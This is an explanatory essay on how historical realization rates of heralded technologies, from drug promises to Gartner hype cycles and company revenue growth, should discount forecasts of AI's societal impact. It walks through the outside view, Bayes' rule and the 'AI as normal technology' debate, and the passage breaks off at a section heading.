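# How far past technology hype should lower our estimate of AI's impact

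## What a realization rate is, and how it turns into a discount

Long before forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) would transform society, inventors, companies, journalists and investors predicted large social effects from other new technologies, and many of those predictions failed. A *heralded technology* is one that people publicly predicted would have a large effect on society, before anyone knew the outcome. The *realization rate* is the share of heralded technologies, or of specific predictions about them, that came true by a stated standard and date. A low rate is a reason to believe the next such forecast less than the forecaster does. How much less depends on the rate and on what else we know about the new case.

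Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, grew out of work that began in 1965 on the venom of a Brazilian pit viper. People have used it since 1981, and *Cardioprotective Role of Captopril* places it and the other ACE inhibitors (drugs that block an enzyme involved in raising blood pressure) among the first-line treatments for the condition. NXY-059, a drug for stroke, also showed substantial promise in animal studies but then failed in human trials, according to *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024).

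Neither drug promised change on the scale that people now predict for AI, but a forecaster faces the same problem in judging all these promises. A forecaster who takes the *inside view* studies the details of the new case, such as how the drug works, how large the effect was, and who is behind it. One who takes the *outside view* sets those details aside and asks how similar past cases turned out. Those past cases are the *reference class*. The frequency of an outcome within that class is the *base rate*, and a realization rate is the base rate at which promises come true.

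### Where the outside view comes from

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman encountered the distinction in the 1970s, while leading a team that was writing a school textbook on judgment for the Israeli Ministry of Education. He recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of work, each member privately wrote down how long the rest would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could recall none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He ranked the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all of this when he wrote down his own guess, which was in the same range as the others.

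The team carried on anyway. The book took eight more years and nobody ever used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He defends the method for a more general reason, which is that a well-chosen class of similar cases gives a rough estimate that forecasters can then adjust for the particulars of their own case.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky set out a formal version for the US military's research agency. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, separated singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about outcomes in similar cases. People lean on the singular kind, they held, even when it is scanty and unreliable. Their remedy has five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates how outcomes spread within it, makes an intuitive guess about the case, judges how well such guesses track outcomes,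 and then moves the guess toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between guesses and outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category where the average is 4,000, and can pick the better seller from a pair 80 percent of the time. Then ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. If the publisher's guesses were unrelated to sales, ρ would be zero and every book would get the same forecast of 4,000.

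Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged an objection to their own procedure that matters a good deal for AI. A method that pulls every forecast toward the average will almost never predict an exceptional outcome, one beyond anything yet observed. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of titles, but it is less reassuring where missing one exception would do more harm than a long run of false alarms.

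They also allowed that some problems, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukemia will be found, are close to unique and have little distributional information. Sometimes a change of units helps. Development projects in different technologies may be impossible to compare by cost but quite easy to compare by percentage overrun. Similarly, a stroke drug and a language model have little in common, but a realization rate lets us compare them by whether the promises made about them came true.

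Kahneman and Lovallo applied the idea to business in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They traced over-optimistic forecasts to the habit of treating each problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a practical method called reference class forecasting. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) presented the method's first practical use, which was to forecast the costs of large transport projects. The American Planning Association had endorsed the method in 2005, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013).

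Planners had been ignoring a poor record. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of major projects in 20 countries in which nine out of ten ran over budget. In a set of 44 urban rail projects, costs averaged 45 percent above forecast and ridership averaged half the forecast. The RAND Corporation found that 44 pioneering chemical plants cost more than twice their initial estimates. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute such errors partly to delusion, the honest optimism of people absorbed in their own plan, and partly to deception, in which promoters skew the numbers to win funding. An outside view helps against both because it doesn't rely on the promoter's account of the project.

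*Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that writers now use both terms in several related senses, and that Kokotajlo proposed replacing them with less ambiguous ones in 2021. Only the narrow sense of "outside view", a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases, is useful for realization rates.

### Three claims about AI

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called AI "more profound than fire or electricity". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, quote the remark, and complain that people who speak of AI transforming things are often unclear about what would qualify. Most of what people assert falls under one of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

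- (a) AI will be in lasting, widespread use.
- (b) AI is a general-purpose technology with measurable effects on productivity.
- (c) AI will be transformative, bringing change comparable to the industrial revolution.

Claim (a) is the easiest to satisfy. The QWERTY keyboard layout, patented in 1878 and still dominant, satisfies it, but few people would say the layout remade the economy.

A *general-purpose technology*, in the definition that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt, starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, with many different uses and spillover effects. Electricity, the steam engine and computers are the usual examples. Requiring measurable productivity gains makes claim (b) stricter and slower to settle. Economists often find that these gains arrive only after much complementary invention, so a technology can be on its way to meeting (b) for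 years before any gains appear in the statistics.

*Transformative AI*, the subject of claim (c), must meet a much higher standard. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reserve the term "production revolutions" for the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Electricity and the internal combustion engine changed daily life enormously, but in their judgment neither changed the nature of civilization the way farming did. So electricity, the model case for (b), would not meet the standard in (c).

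In practice, anyone who accepts (c) also has to accept (a) and (b), so the probability can only fall as the claim gets stronger. A rate measured for one claim therefore cannot be used for another. If half of all heralded technologies came into lasting use, that rate would be a fair starting point for (a) but nearly worthless for (c), because industrial revolutions are much rarer than technologies that stay in use. Likewise, the rarity of industrial revolutions is no reason to doubt that people will keep using a product.

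### From a rate to a probability

A base rate supplies the starting point. Bayes' rule gives the size of the step that new evidence justifies, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1:4. *Prior odds* are the odds before the new evidence comes in. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

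final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis 2006) gives an example of the rule in which the prior odds that a treatment works are 1:10. A small trial with 20 percent power will detect a working treatment one time in five. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, it will also give a positive result for a useless treatment one time in twenty. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives final odds of 4:10. A treatment with a statistically significant result from such a trial therefore has only about a 28 percent chance of working.

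People tend to forget the second half of the likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence would turn up if the claim were false. In an example from Ioannidis, the cover of *Nature* announced in 1994 the discovery of the osteoporosis gene, variants of which supposedly explained 75 percent of the genetic variability in bone density. More than 100 studies tried to replicate the finding, and one analysis of them produced a p-value of 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Then a collaboration with about a hundred times the original sample found no association with bone density or fractures. Selective publication can produce seemingly overwhelming evidence for a false claim almost as easily as for a true one, so the likelihood ratio is not far above one.

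Treating a base rate as a prior can also lead a forecaster to count the same evidence twice. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished a base rate, which is a kind of data, from a prior, which is whatever one believed before the latest evidence arrived. A realization rate can serve as the prior only if it doesn't already reflect the evidence that follows. If the reference class holds only technologies that reached a billion users, a forecaster cannot then raise the odds for AI because it has a billion users.

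### One hundred and one promises

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, collected the kind of record needed to apply the rule. They searched six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, from 1979 to 1983 for every article that clearly promised a new treatment or preventive measure, and found 101. Crowley, in a comment quoted in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, put the number of articles searched at about 25,000.

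By October 2002, 27 of the 101 technologies had been tested in a published randomized trial, and 19 had a favorable result in at least one trial. Five were licensed for clinical use, and one was widely used. Crowley identifies that one as the ACE inhibitors, the drug family that includes captopril.

The realization rate for licensing is therefore 5 in 101, or about 5 percent, which gives prior odds of 5:96. Suppose a reader then learns that one of these technologies has had a positive randomized trial. Ioannidis, describing the 19 with positive trials, writes that "only five of them" are in licensed use, so all five licensed technologies belong to that group:

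| | Licensed by 2002 | Not licensed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive randomized trial | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| No positive trial | 0 | 82 | 82 |
| Total | 5 | 96 | 101 |

Regulators ordinarily ask for a positive trial, and all 5 of the licensed technologies had one. Of the 96 others, 14 had one too, or 14.6 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.146, about 6.9. Multiplying the prior odds of 5:96 by 6.9 gives posterior odds of 5:14, a probability of 26 percent. The table gives the same result directly, as 5 out of 19, but the longer method is useful when there is no table and the likelihood ratio has to come from somewhere else.

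The *discount* is how far below face value one takes a claim. It equals one minus the ratio of the final probability to the probability the claimant gives. If a scientist had put the chance of a license at 80 percent, the right discount was 94 percent on the promise alone and 67 percent after a positive trial. Most of the discount remained even after good evidence because the starting rate was so low.

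Overlapping evidence should be counted only once. Reaching a randomized trial has a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, since all 5 licensed technologies got that far and only 22 of the others did. Multiplying by 4.4 for the trial and again by 6.9 for the positive result would raise the probability to 61 percent, more than double the correct figure, because the 6.9 already accounts for reaching a trial. Given that the trial took place, the positive result adds a factor of only 1.6. Users, revenue and investment overlap in much the same way when people cite them as separate signs that AI is real.

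The standard of success matters as much as the evidence. If success means wide use instead of licensing, the rate falls to 1 in 101, the likelihood ratio of a positive trial is about 5.6, and the final probability is 1 in 19, or 5 percent. That is a fifth of the probability of licensing for the same promise and the same trial.

### What predicted success

Industry involvement in the original publication was the strongest predictor of reaching human trials. When the publication had an industry-affiliated author, testing came about eight times faster (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 19). A technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to get one.

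*Materializing research promises* (Ioannidis, 2004) suggests that companies mostly developed lines of research they had been part of from the start and seldom picked up anyone else's. That is a simpler explanation than companies knowing which science will work. If it is right, industry backing is good evidence that somebody will run the trial but weaker evidence that the treatment works.

A later count does connect industry funding to final adoption. *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (Waters and Prasad, 2021) searched for cancer articles from 1999 to 2009 that used words such as "breakthrough" or "groundbreaking". It traced 70 distinct claims, and 12 of them (17 percent) entered clinical practice. Among articles that reported industry funding, 5 of 11 led to an adopted therapy, compared with 6 of 59 without it. The likelihood ratio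 for industry funding is therefore about 4.5, which raises the odds of adoption from 11:59 to 5:6, a probability of 45 percent.

The figure is less reliable than it looks. Two of the five funded successes concern the same prostate cancer treatment, sipuleucel-T. Five of the 17 articles that Waters and Prasad count as successes appeared less than a year before the approval they predicted, when predicting it was not very hard. This probably explains some of the gap between their 17 percent and the earlier 5 percent. Adoption was also a lenient standard, since only five of the twelve approvals had been shown to lengthen patients' lives, by a median of 2.8 months.

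The 2024 analysis by Ineichen and colleagues is larger and reaches a similar figure by a different method. They used 122 systematic reviews to follow 281 therapies first tested in animals at least ten years earlier. Half had reached some human study, 40 percent had reached a randomized trial, and 5 percent had won regulatory approval. The match with 5 in 101 is partly luck. This analysis included therapies because they had been tested in animals, whether or not a famous journal had published a promise about them. The approval rate also varies widely by field. It was 1 percent for the 166 circulatory disease therapies and 20 percent for the 15 cancer therapies. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that such reviews may favor fields that already have some successes, in which case 5 percent is too high.

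They also found, more oddly, that animal and human studies tended to agree. Positive findings were 86% as common in human studies as in animal studies, yet approval rarely followed. Ineichen and colleagues lean toward the explanation that weak designs at both stages, such as missing randomization and blinding, produced matching but unreliable results. If so, a positive human study adds little to the evidence from a positive animal study.

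### Why the sum is harder for AI

The 101 promises came from a systematic search of six journals over five years, so the count includes failures that everyone has since forgotten. Nobody has a similar register for technology as a whole. Memory is a bad substitute because people remember the triumphs and the famous flops and forget the rest. Even a count of the technologies on Gartner's yearly hype charts covers only what that one research firm chose to chart.

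Medical outcomes are also easier to settle, because a regulator decides whether to license a drug and the drug's promoter can't redefine what counts as licensed. People can argue indefinitely about whether a technology "changed society", and they can change the criteria afterwards. Separating claims (a), (b) and (c) reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found that existing definitions of transformative AI are vague on the key point of what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like.

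The other difficulty is the small number of cases. Only five of the 101 cases succeeded, so a standard 95 percent interval for the licensing rate runs from about 2 to 11 percent. The 26 percent figure rests on 19 cases, and its interval runs from about 9 to 51 percent. For claim (c), there are at most two past successes and no agreed list of failures. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note two earlier waves of excitement about AI, in the 1950s and the 1980s, each followed by an "AI winter" of lost interest. One forecaster may count these as two failures and another as early stages of a single case that is still undecided, and the rate changes with that choice.

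The likelihood ratio becomes the least reliable number. In the medical case, it came from counting the 14 technologies that had a positive trial but no license. For AI, somebody has to estimate how many technologies gained users, revenue and test results like AI's and then fell short of what people had promised.

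## The case for starting from the historical rate and moving slowly

Because the likelihood ratio for AI is so uncertain, some forecasters prefer to stay near the historical rate and move away from it only gradually. They may still think AI is useful. They argue that AI looks exceptional for the same kinds of reasons earlier technologies did, and that the record already shows how poorly those reasons predicted impact.

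*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) opens with Kahneman's remark on how readily people neglect the statistics of past cases. This mistake is easier to make with AI than with most technologies, because anyone can try a chatbot for a minute and be impressed, while finding out about the technologies that impressed people in 1998 and then disappeared takes some effort.

People in earlier booms also had reasons to think the historical record didn't apply to them. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) describes how futurologists in the 1990s expected everyone to do all their shopping online within a couple of years. The market crashed in 2000, and 135 big internet companies failed. AI has had its own busts, known as AI winters, the first of which followed the excitement over ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot.

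Expertise in AI does little to prevent bad forecasts of its impact. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank contrast this with projections that radiology will grow for decades. Narayanan adds that the profession doesn't seem to be surviving because of any particular skill at which radiologists still beat AI. Hinton may therefore have predicted AI's abilities roughly correctly but misjudged their effect on jobs.

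Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026, has a similar record. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls his technical predictions eerily accurate but his predictions about social effects mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor picked both examples to support their own view, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail. But the examples do suggest that we should discount a forecast of AI's capabilities less than a forecast of its social effects.

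An obvious objection is that the enthusiasts were sometimes right. Railways transformed Britain after the railway bubble burst, and people now shop online. In both cases the enthusiasts were wrong about dates and share prices but right about the technology. A forecaster who dismissed their arguments because similar arguments accompany every boom would have missed two of the largest changes of the past two centuries. Whether dismissing such arguments is still the better policy depends on how many other booms came to nothing, so we need to count them.

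### Counting the technologies on Gartner's charts

Gartner, a research firm, has published a yearly chart of emerging technologies since 1995, placing each one on a curve called the hype cycle. The curve rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly to productive use, so it presents disappointment as just a stage on the way to success.

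Michael Mullany, a venture investor, looked for a review of Gartner's old hype cycle charts, found nothing useful, and did one himself. Mullany (2016), in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, notes that the technologies on the 1995 chart alone had very different fates. Object-oriented programming, a way of organizing software, became so common that nobody remarks on it any more. Emergent computing dropped out of public consciousness. Speech recognition, which had looked almost ready, needed decades more. His firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well." His lessons, as *Worth Reading* (2020) lists them, include that many technologies simply die. They also include the opposite kind of error, in which nobody noticed some major technologies even while they were becoming mainstream.

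The Economist extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that "maybe a fifth" of technologies go through the whole cycle from innovation to excitement to despondency to wide adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not rise again.

Neither figure can serve as the realization rate for technology in general. The one-fifth is the share of technologies that succeeded after a euphoric peak and a bust, so it leaves out successes such as cloud computing, solar power and social media, which spread without that cycle. The six in ten covers only technologies that had already disappointed people.

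Together, though, the two figures give a rough range for the overall adoption rate. If a fifth of all technologies complete the cycle, and four in ten of those that enter the trough come out again, then about half must have entered it (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5), assuming that coming out of the trough means reaching wide adoption. The Economist does not report how many of the half that never entered the trough were widely adopted, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent. That is well above the 5 percent of medical promises that ended in a license, and the range is too wide to support much of a discount on its own.

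The data are also subjective. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it is hard to say anything definitive about them because they are "vibe-based". Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, points out that some technologies vanish from later editions of the chart. Smartphones first appeared in 2006, already past the trough, and apparently never had a peak. A technology that drops off the chart may have failed or become too ordinary to list, and whoever does the counting has to decide which.

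Most importantly, The Economist counted adoption, so its figures are evidence only for or against claim (a), that AI will be in lasting and widespread use. Cloud computing counts as a success by that measure, though few people would compare its impact to that of the industrial revolution.

It isn't even clear where AI sits on the curve. In spring 2025, Quagliotto reported in *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* that John Lovelock of Gartner saw many company bosses sliding into the trough and expected it to last until the end of 2026. The share of companies abandoning most of their generative AI pilot projects had risen from 17 to 42 percent in a year. Over the same months, ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled to about 800 million. A forecaster who looked at companies would start from the four-in-ten recovery rate, but consumer use showed no trough.

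### OpenAI's forecast against 75 years of company growth

Company accounts avoid most of these problems because sales are numerical and audited. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) used such accounts to test OpenAI's projection, made in the fall of 2025, that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029. That would be a 39-fold increase, or growth of 108 percent a year.

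The reference class consists of 18,897 records of U.S. public companies from 1950 to 2024 that started a five-year period with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. Sales growth averaged 7.0 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, and no company had grown as fast as OpenAI's forecast required.

The forecast is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, since (108 − 7) / 10.6 ≈ 9.5. That puts it far outside past experience, but the 9.5 shouldn't be turned into a probability. A normal bell curve would make the forecast practically impossible, but Mauboussin and Callahan warn in a note that company growth doesn't follow one and that extreme results are much more common than it implies. For example, about one company in a thousand grew by 55 to 60 percent a year, where a bell curve predicts effectively none.

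The one-in-a-thousand result, growth of 55 to 60 percent a year, would have taken OpenAI's revenue from $3.7 billion to between $33 billion and $39 billion in 2029. According to Fortune, the company's annualized revenue had already reached about $50 billion by November 2026.

The second test was Oracle's forecast that its cloud revenue would grow from $10 billion in fiscal 2025 to $166 billion in fiscal 2030, or 75 percent a year. No company that started with at least $5.6 billion in sales had grown that fast over five years. The comparison is a little unfair to Oracle, because it compares one division with whole companies, and Oracle had already signed contracts for much future work. But those contracts will produce the expected revenue only if the customers can pay. OpenAI and Oracle are also partners in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure, so their two forecasts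 could easily fail together.

The data centers AI needs are large projects, and large projects have a poor record. In Flyvbjerg's database of 16,000 such projects in 136 countries, about 48 percent came in on budget, 8.5 percent were on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. Data centers may do better because builders increasingly use modular designs, which have a better record than one-off structures. But they also need electricity and specialized hardware, and a shortage of either can delay a project that has otherwise gone well.

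### How a count of zero becomes a small prior

If a forecaster starts from a base rate of zero, no amount of evidence can change the forecast under Bayes' rule, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Mauboussin and Callahan mention the two common ways around this.

One way to estimate the success rate when all N past cases failed is to use 3/N. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in N independent cases is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives pN ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/N. This is an upper limit, the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible after N failures.

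The other is Laplace's rule, (successes + 1) / (cases + 2), which becomes 1/(N + 2) after N cases with no successes. It gives the average of the plausible rates if every rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand.

With 18,897 records, the two rules give 0.016 percent and 0.005 percent, so Mauboussin and Callahan put the starting probability at less than 0.1 percent. But both rules assume independent cases, and these records are not independent. They come from only 2,229 companies, about 8.5 records each. A company's five-year records starting in 1990 and 1991, for example, share four years.

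Counting each company once makes a large difference. The last row of the table is a made-up case in which a critic argues that only 20 of the companies were selling something as new in its day as generative AI is today.

| What counts as one case | N | 3/N | 1/(N + 2) | Likelihood ratio needed to get from 1/(N + 2) to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year record | 18,897 | 0.016% | 0.005% | 2,100 |
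| Separate company | 2,229 | 0.13% | 0.045% | 248 |
| Company with a comparably new product (hypothetical) | 20 | 15% | 4.5% | 2.3 |

If we count separate companies, 3/N rises above the 0.1% that was supposed to be the ceiling. With 20 companies, 3/N is 15%, and the prior is hardly an obstacle. The facts about OpenAI are the same in every row. When there are no successes to count, the prior depends entirely on how many failures the forecaster considers relevant.

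Mauboussin and Callahan also ran their test with 2025 as the starting year. OpenAI expected about $13 billion in sales that year and forecast $200 billion for 2030, which requires growth of 72.7 percent a year. Among almost 3,700 records of companies that started with $10 billion to $15 billion in sales, they again found none that had grown that fast. Laplace's rule now gives 0.027 percent, five times the earlier figure, mostly because there are fewer companies of this size to count. Using a wider class of companies would undo the increase, since they also found no match among more than 16,400 records of companies with at least $6.5 billion in sales.

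So the count supports calling such growth unprecedented among large U.S. public companies, but the data aren't precise enough to support a specific small number such as 0.005 percent.

### How far to move from the prior

Mauboussin and Callahan give two reasons to raise the prior. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while TikTok took nine months, Instagram 28 months and the telephone 75 years. OpenAI's sales also grew by about 250 percent in 2025, well above the 108 percent it needed. But they caution that many users pay nothing and that growth usually slows as a company gets bigger.

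Narayanan and Kapoor's guide criticizes the same comparison of user numbers. Social networks are of little use until one's friends join, so they start more slowly than a chatbot that is useful on the first day. In two months, curious people can try a product, but nobody has time to change how they work. A year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users. Threads, a social app, started at least as fast and turned out to be something of a failure. In terms of Bayes' rule, their argument is that fast early sign-ups are common among products that later disappoint, which would keep the likelihood ratio low. The criticism applies less to the sales figures, because curiosity alone rarely produces billions of dollars in subscriptions.

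Mauboussin and Callahan don't give a size for either adjustment, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose that every company that will meet such a forecast has a first year as good as OpenAI's, and that only one in 500 of the others does. The likelihood ratio is then 500. Starting from the 2,229 companies, the probability rises from 0.045 percent to 18 percent. Starting from the 18,897 records, it rises only to 2.6 percent. The one in 500 is invented, but the example shows that evidence rarely seen among failures can greatly raise a tiny prior.

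Mauboussin and Callahan cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that "superforecasters", roughly the top two percent of participants in a large forecasting tournament, rarely used Bayes' theorem formally but kept adjusting their views in proportion to the weight of the evidence. That is good advice, but it supports small steps only when each piece of news is weak, and a large step when a piece of evidence is strong. Press coverage and investment are weak evidence during a boom because technologies that fail attract them too.

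Conversely, Mauboussin wrote in a 2021 paper, excerpted in Hopkins (2021), *Michael Mauboussin*, that relying too much on base rates leads to bad forecasts if the statistics of the reference class shift over time. He argued that firms built on intangible assets such as software would show higher growth and a wider spread of outcomes. He still thought forecasters use base rates less often than they should.

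Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (May 2026) responds to readers' objections about the February report's handling of inflation, choice of reference class and treatment of groundbreaking technologies. The February growth rates were nominal, so inflation made companies in the 1970s look as if they grew faster than they did in real terms. Adjusting for it would make the historical record look slightly worse, but a few points a year matter little against a target of 108 percent.

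The choice of reference class matters more. The original sample covered every industry, including companies that nobody would expect to grow like a software business. That helps OpenAI's case, and the follow-up also counts the fast growth of intangible-intensive businesses in the company's favor. But it also notes that there have been many disruptive innovations since 1950. The companies that sold them are already in the records, and none grew this fast from this size.

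Acquisitions also count against the forecast. Most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there by buying other companies. Without them, the record for companies that grew by selling more of their own products is even weaker. OpenAI could also make acquisitions, but then reaching $145 billion would be less evidence of demand for AI.

Both authors work for an investment manager, which shapes the question they ask. *The Base Rate Book* holds that a successful active investor needs a forecast that differs from the market's, so doubting popular projections is part of the job. Whether OpenAI will meet its sales target is a reasonable question for someone deciding whether to buy shares, but it is much narrower than whether AI will change society. OpenAI could miss its target because Anthropic or Google took its customers, or because competition pushed prices down, and AI might spread faster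 as a result. The small prior applies to one company's sales forecast, and it would be a mistake to use it for claim (b) or (c).

### How slowly past technologies spread

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how long predictions take to come true, whereas Gartner's charts and company sales are mainly evidence of whether predictions come true at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's transformative effects will arrive over decades, even if the technology keeps improving fast.

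"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI affects society into stages, each with its own speed and limits. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products that people can use. Then individuals have to learn when the products help, and organizations, laws and professional norms have to adjust. A model that passes the bar exam may be too unreliable for a law firm, and answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

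Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. In *Diffusion of new technologies*, Carlson (2011) writes that electric motors took nearly two decades after their demonstration to reach 5 percent of U.S. manufacturing, and another two decades to reach 50 percent. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong cites the economic historian Paul David's finding that factories needed nearly half a century to reorganize themselves around the dynamo. The large gains came after owners had changed how the whole factory worked, which was harder than buying motors. The economist Tyler Cowen makes the same point about AI in *Human life in a post AGI world*. He mentions people at Anthropic who expect society to rebuild itself around AI within a year or two, and calls that expectation very wrong because the human bottlenecks are slow.

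These technologies all succeeded, so their history can only help us estimate when AI might succeed, not whether it will. Even for timing, the sample is small and may not be a good guide to software. Carlson also reports anecdotal signs that adoption is speeding up, such as computer prices falling nearly twice as fast as those of electricity and motor vehicles had. Chatbots may also spread faster because they need no wiring and a new version reaches every user on the day of its release.

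Narayanan and Kapoor accept that last point but think it matters little, because "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. They say that removing the delay in access probably sped up the whole process only slightly. Others have reached similar conclusions more recently. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the revolution could take a century. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

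The word "normal" has caused a good deal of confusion, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that AI will be minor. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics." Their latest joint statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026), describes advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology and argues that human and organizational change will limit the pace more than progress in capabilities will.

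Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the best-known argument for moving slowly, fully accept claim (a). They say that AI isn't going away and won't become a niche like crypto. They also accept something close to claim (c), given enough time. Their discount applies to dates. They would probably apply a very large discount to a prediction of an industrial revolution by 2030, but might apply hardly any to a prediction of one by 2070. They have not tried to put probabilities on any of this, so the exact size of the discount is unknown.

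Some critics reply that this concedes too much to still call AI normal. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, notes that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI, which would be unlike any earlier technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that safety rules and organizations slow adoption, but still predicts that AI will change what it means to be human more than any invention before it.

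A more damaging objection to the analogy is that AI might help redesign the workplaces that adopt it. Factories electrified slowly because people had to redesign them, and the dynamo couldn't help with that. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can keep gaining abilities until it can do everything humans do, including managing other AIs. He has yet to hear a reason why it couldn't, and thinks the burden of proof has moved to those who say it can't. If he is right, the slowest stages on Narayanan and Kapoor's list could speed up along with the rest. Laws, clinical trials and public trust would still take time, because they depend on other people's consent and on how long it takes to watch for side effects.

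The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, emphasizes recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in 2025 that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. On their account, news about capabilities should hardly change anyone's view of the pace. They told readers not to adopt their view because GPT-5 disappointed, or abandon it because of the next breakthrough. This position is consistent, but it means that news about capabilities, the fastest-moving evidence about AI, can barely count against it.

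They have since taken the possibility of self-improvement more seriously. In his July keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, arrives. In November, Kapoor and his co-authors announced plans to measure progress toward self-improvement. They reported that in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They also see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones.

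Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their thesis might be wrong, and that if it is, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. A forecaster who gives their account a 75 percent chance should therefore assign the other 25 percent to a much faster transformation, instead of moving every predicted date a few years earlier.

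## The case that AI's own results now outweigh the historical rate

Other forecasters think the historical rate was a good guide when AI had few results to judge. They think AI's own results are now better evidence, and that skeptics are still relying on a rough estimate.

### Taking the discount once

AI's membership in a class with a poor record justifies lowering the odds once, however many people predict great things for it. Suppose only a fifth of heralded technologies come into lasting use, the bottom of the range that The Economist's figures allow. The prior odds for AI are then 1:4, or 20 percent. They should stay there after a chief executive, a bank and a newspaper have all predicted great things for AI, because the predictions concern the same technology and the later ones reveal nothing new about its class. A reader who started from even odds and divided them by four for each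 prediction would wrongly arrive at 1:64, or 1.5 percent.

The rule has limits. The 20 percent starting rate applies only to claim (a), lasting and widespread use. Claim (c), a change comparable to the industrial revolution, needs a lower one. A forecaster's missed deadline is also evidence about that forecaster's reliability. Writing the number down helps because people can easily say they have already allowed for the hype when they haven't.

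### How far a measurement can replace the promise

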